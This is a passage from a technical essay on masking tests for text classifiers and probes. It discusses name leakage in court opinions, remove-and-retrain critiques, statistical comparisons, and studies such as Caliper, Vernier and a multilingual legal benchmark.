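so about 22% of the opinions would still contain the judge's name. In practice the misses won't be independent, because a program that fails on an unusual surname once will probably fail on it again. In the extreme case, 3% of the opinions would keep all eight mentions and the rest would keep none. Fewer opinions would leak, but they might all come from the same one or two judges, which makes the name easy for a classifier to learn.

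A second pass greatly reduces scattered misses. Once the program has found a name anywhere in a document, the researcher can replace every other copy of it there, so the name survives only if the program missed all eight mentions. The second pass can't remove a surname that the program never recognises, so she should also search for the judges' names from a list.

### Training and testing on raw or masked texts

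The researcher can train on either the raw or the masked texts, and test on either. Researchers can use each combination to answer a different question.

| Training texts | Test texts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | How well does the classifier do on this collection? |
| Raw | Masked | How much does this classifier depend on the markers? |
| Masked | Masked | How well can a classifier predict the label without the markers? |
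| Masked | Raw | Does a classifier trained without the markers work on ordinary texts? |

A researcher can find out what an existing classifier relies on by testing it, unchanged, on masked texts. Because the classifier was not trained on texts full of placeholders, some of the drop in its score may come from the unfamiliar input. Training a new classifier on masked texts avoids this problem, but the new classifier may use other cues and score much higher than the old one on the same masked texts. In scikit-learn's newsgroup example, the two scores were almost equal, so retraining made little difference.

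Training on masked opinions and testing on raw ones is useful if a researcher wants to use the classifier on unedited opinions. It also shows whether the classifier depends on the placeholders. If the classifier scores 85% on masked opinions and 70% on raw ones, it has probably learned something from the placeholders themselves.

Published studies often report only some of these combinations. Şulea and colleagues trained and tested only on masked rulings, so one cannot tell from their scores how much the label words would have added. Ovcharov did not train the language models and changed only the texts they classified. That design resembles training on raw text and testing on both raw and masked text, because the models' pre-training texts contained names.

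The researcher should use the same split into training and test documents for both the raw and masked runs. If she draws a new random split for the masked run, part of the difference between the scores will come from the change of split.

If a language model writes out its answer, the researcher should also check whether masking changed the answer's form. When Ovcharov asked for the type of Lithuanian court, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave multi-line answers for 89 raw documents and 226 masked ones. The scoring program read only the first line, so some of the model's lost accuracy came from formatting. In Parfenova's experiment, 87.9% of Llama's replies contained a readable move with the original explanations, compared with 43.6% with the strict mask. But the share of readable replies with the right move also fell, from about 77% to 17%, so formatting explains only part of the lost accuracy.

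### Masking for an activation probe

The same four combinations apply to probes, with new activations recorded from the masked text. Keeping the original activations and skipping those at the names' positions takes less compute, but the activations at later words still contain any information that attention copied from the names.

In a hypothetical example, a probe scores 90% on raw opinions, 88% when a researcher skips the name positions, and 78% when she masks the names in the text and recomputes the activations. If she had only skipped the name positions, she would have concluded that names hardly matter. The further 10-point drop suggests that the probe was using information about the names that had reached other positions.

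Recomputing activations on the masked text can shift the position of every word after a tag, because the tag may split into more or fewer tokens than the name it replaces. A probe that uses the last token therefore has to take the last token of the masked text. A probe that averages over the text will include the activations at the tags, so the researcher should try the average with and without them.

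She could also leave the text alone and block attention to the name. This means setting $a_{ij}$ in the earlier attention formula to zero in every layer, for every name position *j* and every token *i* outside the name, and leaving the name's activations out of the probe's input. The word positions then stay the same, but the model wasn't trained with such a gap. Editing the activations directly, for example by removing a direction associated with the name, is a different kind of test because it changes what the model has computed and leaves the text unchanged.

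### Comparing the two scores

In an invented example, a classifier trained on raw texts labels 1,000 test texts, half from each of two classes, first raw and then masked. It gets 90% right on the raw texts and 78% on the masked ones, a drop of 12 percentage points.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret without the majority baseline, which is 50% here. The *retained share* takes it into account:

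$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{masked accuracy} - \text{majority baseline}}{\text{raw accuracy} - \text{majority baseline}} = \frac{78 - 50}{90 - 50} = 0.70$$

The classifier keeps 70% of its advantage over always guessing the same class. If one class had made up 75% of the texts, the same two accuracies would have given a retained share of 3/15, or 20%. The measure is unreliable when raw accuracy is close to the baseline, because a small chance difference in either score then changes the ratio greatly.

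Zhu and colleagues used a similar ratio to compare simulated laboratory results with real ones, but calculated it from the probability a classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis. That works when the same classifier is used on both sets of data. In another of their tests, which used two separately trained classifiers, the average probabilities differed by only 0.002 although the accuracies differed by 13.4 percentage points, because the more accurate classifier was less confident. Retraining on masked texts also produces two classifiers, so the researcher should compare their accuracies.

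The researcher then needs to check whether the drop in score could be due to chance. Because both scores come from the same texts, she can sort the texts by whether the classifier was right on both versions, only the raw one, only the masked one, or neither.

| | Right when masked | Wrong when masked |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when raw** | 750 | 150 |
| **Wrong when raw** | 30 | 70 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 180 texts on which the result changed. If masking made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss, and about 90 would be right only when raw. The actual split is 150 to 30. The test statistic is

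$$\frac{(150-30)^2}{150+30} = 80$$

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 9.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

The 30 texts that the classifier got right only after masking are worth reading. The names in them may have pointed to the wrong class, as when a purposive opinion cites mostly formalist judges.

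McNemar's test treats the texts as independent, which is doubtful if 20 judges wrote all of them. Masking one judge's name could change the result for dozens of his opinions at once. The researcher can allow for this by calculating the drop for each judge separately, or by resampling judges rather than individual texts when estimating the confidence interval.

She also has to allow for the number of tests. Ovcharov compared masked and raw answers for nine models on six tasks, which makes 54 tests, so two or three would be expected to pass the 5% level by chance even if masking had no effect. Ovcharov applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 54 p-values to be below 0.05/54, the next smallest below 0.05/53, and so on until one fails.

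### Masking random words as a control

Any mask damages the text, and some of the 12-point drop may come from that damage. To estimate how much, the researcher makes a third version of each text, using the same placeholder to mask the same number of words, chosen at random from those that are not markers. In the invented example, the classifier gets 88% right on this version, 2 percentage points below its accuracy on the raw texts, so the other 10 points of the drop are specific to the markers.

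One random draw might hit important words by chance, so she should repeat the procedure several times and average the scores. A random draw will also often pick "the" or "of", which a classifier of topics or arguments may hardly need, while names and citations are nouns with a grammatical role in the sentence. A stricter control masks random nouns that are about as common as the markers. If accuracy falls to 84% under that control, only 6 of the 12 points are specific to the markers.

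As a control, Loiseau and colleagues replaced a random 30% of all words in their human rights cases with a placeholder. The average privacy rating rose from 3.25 to 3.56, whereas masking all the marked identifiers had lowered it to 1.39. They conclude that their classifier responds to what is masked and not merely to the presence of placeholders. The fall to 1.39 supports the claim that what is masked matters, but the rise under random masking could mean that placeholders also have an effect of their own, since a classifier may rate a text full of redactions as more private. They attribute the rise to lost coherence in texts that still contained identifying details. Deleting the same random words without leaving a placeholder would help to separate the two explanations.

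## What does a drop in accuracy show, and what does no drop show?

A large drop in accuracy on masked text does not prove that the classifier was relying on the markers, nor does a small drop prove that it had found genuine signal, such as the way a judge argues, although researchers usually draw these conclusions. In the invented comparison, accuracy fell from 90% to 78%. Masking random words accounted for a few points of that drop, but the rest has several possible explanations.

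### When the mask removes more than markers

A mask can remove information that the classifier was right to use, as when CITATION-1 hides whether a source is a dictionary or a report on road deaths. It can also make a text hard for anyone to follow. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested whether language models answer questions about cause and effect by reasoning or by recalling familiar facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. They replaced the names of the things in each question with placeholders like X1 and X2. Many of the questions came from CLadder, a benchmark of yes/no questions that state the probabilities needed for the answer.

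One CLadder question gives the chance of a ringing alarm as 66% for people who drink coffee and 42% for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee makes a ringing alarm more likely. In the masked version, the probabilities still refer to people who "drink coffee", but the question asks whether "X2 coffee" will increase the chance, so a model has to guess that X2 means "drinking". Another masked question gives probabilities for X3, which stands for freckles, but asks about X2, which stands for "treatment", so the expected answer no longer follows from the numbers. Qwen2.5-14B answered both original questions correctly and both masked ones incorrectly, but neither mistake is good evidence that it relied on familiar names.

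A score can also fall because the model words its answers differently and the scoring program can't read them, as happened in Ovcharov's legal benchmark.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ordinary opinions may also fail on masked text because the placeholders are unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be for photographs. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New ResNet-50 classifiers trained on images altered in the same way averaged 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still present in the remaining tenth of the pixels, but the original classifier could not use it.

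Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend retraining before comparing accuracy. In their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), they remove the chosen features from both the training and test data, train a new classifier from scratch, and measure how far its accuracy falls below the original's. They developed ROAR to evaluate methods that rank the parts of an input by their importance to a classifier. Training and testing on masked opinions follows the same design.

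The problem may be smaller for text. In scikit-learn's newsgroup example, retraining brought no improvement, probably because missing words just drop out of a word-count classifier's calculation. Masking can disrupt neural networks in more ways because they process whole sentences.

### What the text contains and what the classifier uses

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the original very likely used the removed features. But the size of that drop depends on what the texts contain, and is weak evidence of how much the original classifier relied on any part of them.

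*Mutual information* makes the distinction precise. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When two classes are equally common, learning the label of an opinion is worth 1 bit. Let *Y* be the label, *M* the markers, and *R* the remaining text, including any placeholders. Then

$$I(Y;M,R) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;M \mid R)$$

The left side of the equation is all the information about the label in the raw opinion. On the right, $I(Y;R)$ is the information left after masking, and $I(Y;M \mid R)$ is the information the markers add beyond the remaining text. No term refers to a classifier, so a researcher who retrains on masked text learns about $I(Y;R)$ regardless of how her original classifier made its predictions.

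Suppose that the judges' names predict the class perfectly, and that the best possible classifier for the remaining text is right 85% of the time. The names then carry the full 1 bit. If the remaining text is equally reliable in every opinion, it carries

$$I(Y;R) = 1 + 0.85\log_2 0.85 + 0.15\log_2 0.15 \approx 0.39 \text{ bits}$$

and the names add the other 0.61 bits. The remaining text adds nothing to the names, because anyone who knows the judge already knows the class. So the 0.39 bits are available from both sources, and a classifier could have learned to use either.

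The table shows three classifiers that could come out of training on such a collection, half of it formalist and half purposive.

| What the original classifier uses | Raw accuracy | Masked accuracy, same classifier | Masked accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| Names if present, otherwise the remaining text | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| The remaining text only | 85% | 85% | 85% |

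The classifier in the top row uses only names, so it can't tell masked opinions apart. If it gives them all the same label, it gets half of them right. A new classifier trained on the masked opinions reaches 85%, because the remaining text also contains information that predicts the label. If the researcher had only retrained, she would have seen accuracy fall from 100% to 85% and might have wrongly concluded that her original classifier had mostly learned how judges argue, when it had learned only names.

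The retrained scores are the same in every row, so we can't use them to tell the three classifiers apart. We can identify the names-only classifier by testing the original classifiers on masked text. We can then tell the other two apart by their raw accuracy, since no classifier could reach 100% from the remaining text alone.

The conversion between information and accuracy is only approximate. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a given amount of information sets an upper and a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. For two equally common classes and 0.39 bits, the upper bound is about 85%, reached if every opinion is equally informative. The lower bound is about 70%, reached if 39% of the opinions fully reveal their class and the rest contain no information about it.

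Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, criticise the use of retrained accuracy as evidence about the original classifier. In their counterexample, the input is two coin tosses and the label is the result of the first. One masking rule removes whichever toss an explanation method marks as important to the model, which is the first toss half the time and the second toss the other half. A cruder rule ignores the model and always removes the first toss. This destroys all the information about the label, so accuracy drops further after retraining, and by ROAR's standard the cruder rule looks like the better account of the model.

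Song and colleagues found a similar effect in a collection of bird photographs. When they blanked out a random half of each image's pixels and retrained, accuracy was 71.0%. When they instead blanked out a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area, it was 28.2%. Neither mask was based on what a classifier had learned. A similar difference is likely in text between a mask that removes scattered names and one that removes whole opening paragraphs.

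### Training on masked copies from the start

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong with unfamiliar inputs. They argue that the cause of a drop is clear for a particular trained classifier, because the researcher replaced some words and that changed the prediction. Asking how the classifier would have done if masked text had been familiar is, in their view, asking about another classifier with different training.

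Hase and colleagues also object that a classifier's response to an unfamiliar input may not reflect what it learned from its training data, which is what people expect this kind of test to show. If the placeholder never appeared in that data, the response depends largely on accidents, such as the weights' random values before training. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. If a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token, the classifier gives the same answer whatever the word was, and it didn't learn that answer from any training example.

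These accidents can determine the result of a masking test. If 75% of the test opinions were formalist, the names-only classifier could score 75% or 25% on the masked versions, depending on which label it gave when there was no name.

To get classifiers used to missing words, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Classifiers trained this way lost up to 22.9 percentage points less accuracy when words were missing. Their accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets.

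They also compared five ways of removing words from the input of classifiers trained normally. Blocking attention to the words and replacing them with the model's own mask token lowered accuracy the least. The mask token probably did well because it appears throughout the pre-training of models like BERT. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention to them, and setting their input numbers to zero lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. The methods differed very little once the classifiers had been trained on the masked copies.

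This training also changes what the classifier learns. Some of the random copies will lack the judge's name, so the classifier is trained to predict the class without it. The names-only classifier in the table would probably become the one that uses the remaining text when names are missing. A researcher can therefore use the remedy when building a classifier she plans to test later, but not to find out what an existing classifier relies on.

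*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of an existing classifier on randomly masked inputs, then runs the test on the copy, removing no larger a share of any input than in fine-tuning. Since the masks are random, the copy can't learn to predict the label from the position of the gaps. But it too has been trained on text with names missing, and may do better on masked text than the original would. For a classifier that is already in use, the random-word control is still the simplest way to estimate how much accuracy drops because the input is unfamiliar. Swapping names between texts avoids placeholders, though it tests something slightly different.

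### When accuracy does not fall

Accuracy may stay the same because the mask missed some of the names. Even a perfect mask may make no difference if other words carry the same information. If the name of the river beside the court identifies the judge as reliably as his own name does, then $I(Y;M \mid R)$ is zero, and a classifier can keep its full accuracy after masking while still depending entirely on who wrote the opinion. Hooker and colleagues point out that when several features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop.

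The mask itself can also reveal the label. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. If a researcher blanks out the object and retrains, the new classifier only has to find the blank patch. Accuracy stays high, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the object's pixels were unimportant.

The masked extract from Justice Harwell's opinion has the same weakness. If only the formalist court used an opening formula, then FORMULA-1 identifies that court just as well as the original words did. For images, Rong and colleagues fill each gap so that a classifier can't easily tell where it was. The nearest equivalent for names is to substitute other names. The researcher could delete a formula or add a similar opening to the other court's opinions.

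An unchanged score can also come from a model whose predictions don't depend on the text. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) reports that masking every word of the input changed fewer than 2% of the predictions of two language models, Mistral and Llama-2, before they were fine-tuned. The models were strongly biased towards particular labels and predicted them whether or not the words were masked.

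In a similar case, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to every question on two of Yu and Zhou's three benchmarks. It scored 32.9% on both the raw and masked versions of one, and 50.0% on both versions of the other. Yu and Zhou rightly left these results out of their averages. A researcher can catch this problem by checking that raw accuracy is well above the majority baseline and that the classifier uses all of its labels.

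### One drop, two readings

Yu and Zhou's main results show how much can depend on the interpretation of a drop. CLadder suits a masking test well because the names should make no difference to the answer. One question says that 77% of husbands set the alarm, that the alarm rings in 76% of cases when they do, and that it rings in 26% of cases when they don't. The question is whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. Its overall chance of ringing is

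$$0.77 \times 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.26 \approx 0.65$$

so the answer is no, and it would still be no if X2 and X3 replaced "husband" and "alarm".

Yu and Zhou found the clearest drop in accuracy on questions about interventions, such as whether doing one thing makes another more likely. Five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters averaged 61.8% on the original questions and 54.2% on the masked ones. Nine larger models averaged 64.2% and 57.5%. Guessing would give 50%. They conclude that current language models show "little evidence of structural causal reasoning" once the familiar names are gone. They limit this claim to models given no worked examples or extra training.

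Three results suggest that damaged grammar is not the main cause of the drop. The drop was large in stories about topics on which people have strong beliefs, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points), but in stories about water, scores were higher on the masked questions. The average drop was close to zero when the original names were made-up words. It was also close to zero for questions that only ask what the stated probabilities imply, without any intervention.

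The differences between stories are good evidence that familiar names matter. The other two comparisons are weaker, because accuracy started too low to fall much. The models averaged 50.8% on the original questions without an intervention. On the questions with made-up names, two of the five models gave nearly the same answer every time and the other three scored near chance.

The drops on the other two benchmarks were much larger but are harder to interpret. The nine larger models' accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, a test of what would have happened in a changed situation, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE, a test of everyday causes and effects. For these benchmarks, Yu and Zhou masked every noun in both the questions and the answer options. An invented item in the same format would be: "The X1 fell on the X2. What happened next? (a) The X1 shattered. (b) The X1 bounced." Even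 a person who reasons well about causes couldn't answer this without knowing whether X1 is a glass or a ball, so a drop on items like this mostly measures lost information.

Yu, *Caliper*'s first author, offered a different interpretation in a second paper the same month, *Vernier* (Yu, 2026). Yu asks whether masked questions lack something the models need, or whether the models still represent what they need but fail to use it properly. To find out, Yu fine-tuned several models on 1,500 CLadder questions, each in original and masked form, and tested them on 200 others. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 54.5% to 89.3% on masked questions and from 62.5% to 86.8% on the originals. Yu concludes that the models had misread the masked questions and that the content needed for the answer had not been lost.

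The improvement does show that a model can learn to answer masked questions, but this was to be expected for CLadder because the probabilities stay in the text. In terms of the equation above, fine-tuning on masked questions shows that $I(Y;R)$ is high, but it doesn't show what the model was doing before fine-tuning.

Yu therefore looked for evidence inside the models as well. One experiment used an activation probe trained on the original questions to recognise which of 12 groups a question's variable names belonged to. Yu then applied the probe to the masked questions, where those names were missing. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was right 48.0% of the time before the fine-tuning and 69.5% afterwards. The remaining words evidently contain a good deal of information about the missing names, so masking a name doesn't fully remove it. But the probe predicts the type of name, not the answer to the question,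 so it can't show that the model had worked out the right answer and misread it.

The other main experiment was *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Yu ran Qwen2.5-7B, without any fine-tuning, on each original question and copied the activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers, into the run on the masked version. Accuracy on the masked questions rose from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% for the originals. The patched answer matched the model's answer to the original question 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the copied activations came from an unrelated question. This shows that activations at that point largely control the answer. But the copied activations came from a run on the original question, and the model may already have computed its answer by then, so the experiment doesn't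 show that the right answer was present in the masked run.

In one of Yu's comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.0% on original questions and 75.5% on masked ones after fine-tuning on the originals alone, which contain no placeholders. Most of its earlier mistakes on masked questions may therefore have come from an inability to do the calculations rather than from the placeholders. Fine-tuning on both versions added about 14 points, and this further gain fits better with the idea that placeholders had also caused errors.

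Yu also found that fine-tuning on CLadder reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap on CRASS only from 34.0 to 24.8 points, and that some smaller models showed none of the expected internal changes. Yu says the method does not prove that a model has learned a causal procedure, and that fine-tuning may have changed only how the model turns its activations into an answer.

The two papers' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. *Caliper* shows that untrained models do worse without familiar names, and *Vernier* shows that training can remove most of that weakness on the same kind of question. Similarly, a researcher whose judicial classifier fails on masked opinions can say that the classifier as it stands needs the names, but not that it has learned nothing about the arguments. It may have learned something that it can't apply to a text full of placeholders.

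### Success with part of the input

Models sometimes succeed on text that should not be enough for the task, as the classifiers that read one sentence out of two did. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that this is not always a flaw, although researchers often treat it as one. They gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, most of which have four options.

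Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote before choosing an answer. Some of the strategies were shallow. Given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. This was the right answer to the missing question, about exothermic reactions. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the strategy stopped working.

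Other strategies, such as ruling out options that state something false, used knowledge that the questions were meant to test. Sometimes the model guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9% of cases where it did not.

These explanations are imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, though they passed three standard checks. In one, GPT-5 identified the model's chosen option from the explanation alone more than 90% of the time. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training, although no guessed question matched the original word for word.

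Their findings limit what a masking test can show. A high marker-only baseline doesn't prove that a classifier is using an improper shortcut. If a model is given only the citations from an opinion and most are to dictionaries, it might reasonably classify the judge as someone who cares about the ordinary meaning of words. Nor does a good score on masked text prove that the model is working without the names. If a language model can reconstruct a missing question from four short answers, it may also be able to identify a famous opinion and its author from the facts. The masked extract about the word "vehicle" would be easy to identify if it came from a well-known case.

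### What a surviving score supports

If a classifier still beats the majority baseline on masked text, and the researcher has ruled out chance, then the masked text still contains information about the label. This doesn't establish that the information is reasoning style, because it could also come from the topic, the vocabulary of the period, names that the mask missed, or the pattern of the placeholders.

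Accuracy after masking is an upper limit on how well reasoning style predicts the label, because reasoning style is only part of the remaining text. In the invented comparison, masked accuracy was 78% against a majority baseline of 50%. Reasoning style could account for all 28 points of the difference, or for none of them if the classifier was counting topic words like "vehicle".

The limit holds only if the mask left the reasoning intact. If the placeholders hid what kind of authority a judge cited, reasoning style may explain more of the raw score than the masked score suggests. The limit also depends on the classifier. If a word-count classifier scores 60% on masked opinions, a better one might score much higher. To report an upper limit, a researcher should therefore retrain her strongest classifier on the masked opinions and treat its score as an estimate that a better classifier could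 raise.

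## What have masking tests found in text classifiers?

Masking has hardly changed the accuracy of some language models and has cut that of others almost in half, even on the same documents. Ovcharov's *Multi-Legal-Bench*, which uses court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, reports the widest gap.

### Court decisions that contain the answer

National courts publish their decisions in online registries, along with details such as the type of court and the form of the decision. Ovcharov used these details as labels, which is much cheaper than paying lawyers to read thousands of documents. The drawback is that the text of a decision usually contains the same details. Decisions of France's highest civil court open with its name, and Polish judgments have the heading "WYROK" ("judgment").

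To measure how much this gives away, Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that uses no model. It searches the first 1,500 characters of a decision for the names of the possible labels and picks the longest one it finds. If it finds none, it picks the most frequent label. On a Dutch task, the scan distinguished court rulings (*uitspraak*) from advisory opinions (*conclusie*), which come from the Procurator General's office at the Dutch Supreme Court, with 96% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 50%. It also scored 84% on identifying the type of French court and 66% on identifying the form of Polish judgments, with a baseline of 33% for each.

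Part of the leakage came from the Lithuanian registry's website, where every decision had a header giving the type of case, such as civil or criminal. The scan scored 75% on case type with the header and 49% without it, so Ovcharov removed the header and ran the models again. The rest of the leakage comes from the decisions themselves.

Ovcharov therefore masked the label names in the six tasks where the scan had beaten the majority baseline, making 6 to 10 replacements per document on average. The scan's score then fell to about the majority baseline or lower in all six, which confirms that the mask removed the names on the list.

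Nine language models then classified the raw and masked versions without training on the tasks. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task (McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons). The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Task | Scan, raw | Scan, masked | Median change for the models | Largest loss | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
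| Dutch judgment form | 96.5% | 51.2% | −15.6 | −47.5 | 6 of 9 |
| Czech judgment form | 56.3% | 45.8% | −15.5 | −26.0 | 8 of 9 |
| Lithuanian case type | 48.8% | 25.1% | −14.8 | −27.2 | 8 of 9 |
| French judgment form | 45.0% | 16.9% | −13.9 | −30.1 | 7 of 9 |
| Polish judgment form | 66.5% | 33.2% | −8.3 | −11.6 | 6 of 9 |
| French court type | 83.9% | 33.2% | −1.1 | −6.7 | 4 of 9 |

The scan could solve most of the French court-type task, but masking lowered the median model's score on it by only 1.1 points. The models must have had other ways of recognising the court, so a high score for the scan does not show that a model depends on the names.

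On the Polish task, the models scored between 67% and 74% on the raw texts, barely above the scan. In an earlier version of the study, Ovcharov took this as a sign that they were just looking up the names. After masking, the scan fell to 33%, but the models still scored between 57% and 71%. Ovcharov now thinks the models' scores were low because the registry lists judgments and judgments with written reasons as separate classes, and the two are hard to tell apart.

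### Why some models kept their scores

On the raw Dutch decisions, all nine models scored at least 99.4%. After masking, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 100.0% to 99.9%, while Qwen3 32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Qwen3 32B kept about 5% of its advantage over the majority baseline, and Sonnet 5 kept nearly all of its own. The other seven scored in between, including Mistral Large 3 at 84.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 66.9%.

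These losses are unlikely to come from general damage to the text, because the mask changed only about 1% of the roughly 900 words the models received from each decision. Three of the nine models lost half a point or less, so the masked decisions still contained enough information to answer from.

The information left in the texts may have had little to do with legal understanding. Ovcharov deliberately kept structural cues that go with a label without naming it. Every *conclusie* in the collection comes from the Procurator General's office and contains the office's name. Ovcharov believes the successful models relied on that name, which would mean they were identifying the institution that wrote the document. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it because the name was in both versions of the texts. Masking the office's name as well would test it. In the Lithuanian decisions,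 the prefix of the case number gives a similar clue to the type of case.

Sonnet 5 had only one significant loss across the six tasks, of 4.2 points on the Czech decisions. It may be better than the other models at using structural cues, or at guessing the masked words. Its masked scores are an upper bound on what the models can do without the label names, and are compatible with either explanation.

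The models could also have memorised some decisions, since the registries are public. To check, Ovcharov compared accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards with accuracy on decisions up to 2023. Every model scored lower on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, whose training data ended before 2025, lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, but several models with later training data lost at least as much. The comparison shows no sign of memorisation, though it can't rule it out.

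Some of the losses come from how the models formatted their answers, as with Haiku 4.5 on the Lithuanian decisions. On French court type, Maverick gave 65 multi-line answers to the raw texts and 365 to the masked ones, which partly explains its 6.0-point loss. But formatting can't explain the biggest drops. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 points on the Dutch task, or about 330 documents, but gave only 16 multi-line answers to the masked texts.

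Scoring mistakes can change results more than masking does. In the earlier version of the study, the scoring program marked the Czech answer "usnesení" (a procedural resolution) as wrong because its list had the word without the accent. The published scores for Czech judgment form ranged from 0.3% to 74.8%. With the mistake corrected, the same models scored between 69.8% and 93.1%.

### Why masking changed the leading model

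With the label names visible, only two of the six tasks had a model that significantly beat all the others. Qwen3 235B, a larger model in the same family as Qwen3 32B, led on French judgment form, and Mistral Large 3 led on Lithuanian case type. After masking, Sonnet 5 beat every other model on both tasks.

| Model | French form, raw | French form, masked | Lithuanian case type, raw | Lithuanian case type, masked |
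|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 65.7% | 94.6% | 79.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 70.0% | 65.1% | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.2% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

When the label is in the text, a weak model can copy it and score almost as well as a strong one. Removing the label names widened the gap between the best and worst models on every task, including from 0.6 to 47.6 points on the Dutch decisions.

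This doesn't make Sonnet 5 the best model for classifying court decisions in general. No model led on the tasks where the scan had found no leakage, and Ovcharov tested no GPT or Gemini models. The French labels are also unreliable. The registry puts 165 of the 787 documents in a category called "other", although 112 of those 165 are in substance ordinary judgments of the country's highest civil court. No model got more than 2.4% of the 165 right.

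For any benchmark built from a court registry, Ovcharov recommends reporting the majority baseline, the score of a keyword scan and the masked scores of several models. Several models are needed because a researcher who had tested only Sonnet 5 would have concluded that the printed labels hardly mattered.

### Fact-checking and a change of domain

Ovcharov used masking only as a test. Other researchers have trained new classifiers on masked text, hoping they would do better on texts from other sources.

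An early example comes from fact verification, where a program decides whether evidence supports a claim. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, noticed that 91% of the statements containing the phrase "American Author" had the same label. They trained a neural network on FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and tested it on held-out FEVER claims and on data from the Fake News Challenge competition. They then repeated the training with three kinds of mask.

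| Masking of names | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on the Fake News Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.21% | 40.45% |
| Deletion | 70.53% | 29.91% |
| Typed tags | 71.45% | 39.59% |
| Numbered typed tags | 78.45% | 52.60% |

The numbered tags did much better than the others because they show whether the claim and the evidence mention the same person. Suppose the claim is "Harwell wrote the opinion" and the evidence is "Crane wrote the opinion". Plain tags turn both into "PERSON wrote the opinion", so the evidence seems to support the claim. Numbered tags give the two names different numbers. Most of the loss of about 8 points on FEVER with plain tags therefore came from removing information that the task requires, so the loss is weak evidence of how much the original network relied on particular names.

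Suntwal and colleagues credit the 12-point gain on the Fake News Challenge to reduced dependence on names. But plain tags hide the same names and brought no gain on that test set, so hiding names was evidently not enough. The numbered tags also make every match between claim and evidence explicit, which may have helped at least as much as hiding the names. Without them, the network would have to learn to match thousands of different names.

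In the version published later that year, Suntwal and colleagues also replaced other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories of meaning. They reported a gain in the opposite direction too, with accuracy rising by more than 10% when a network trained on masked Fake News Challenge data classified FEVER claims. Networks in 2019 were much weaker than today's models, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

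### False claims about COVID-19

Names are a known source of bias in fake-news detection, and *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to reduce it. *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cues in a classifier of true and false tweets about COVID-19. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the classes) of 98.41 out of 100 on its own dataset.

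The team used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. The classifier gave a lot of weight to the placeholder for web links. After the team removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user names and retrained the classifier, it scored 97.80 and gave weight to names such as Rwanda and Netflix. Replacing people, organisations, places and other named things with tags showing their type lowered the score to 96.34. These scores alone might suggest that the classifier had never depended much on names, links or the other removed features.

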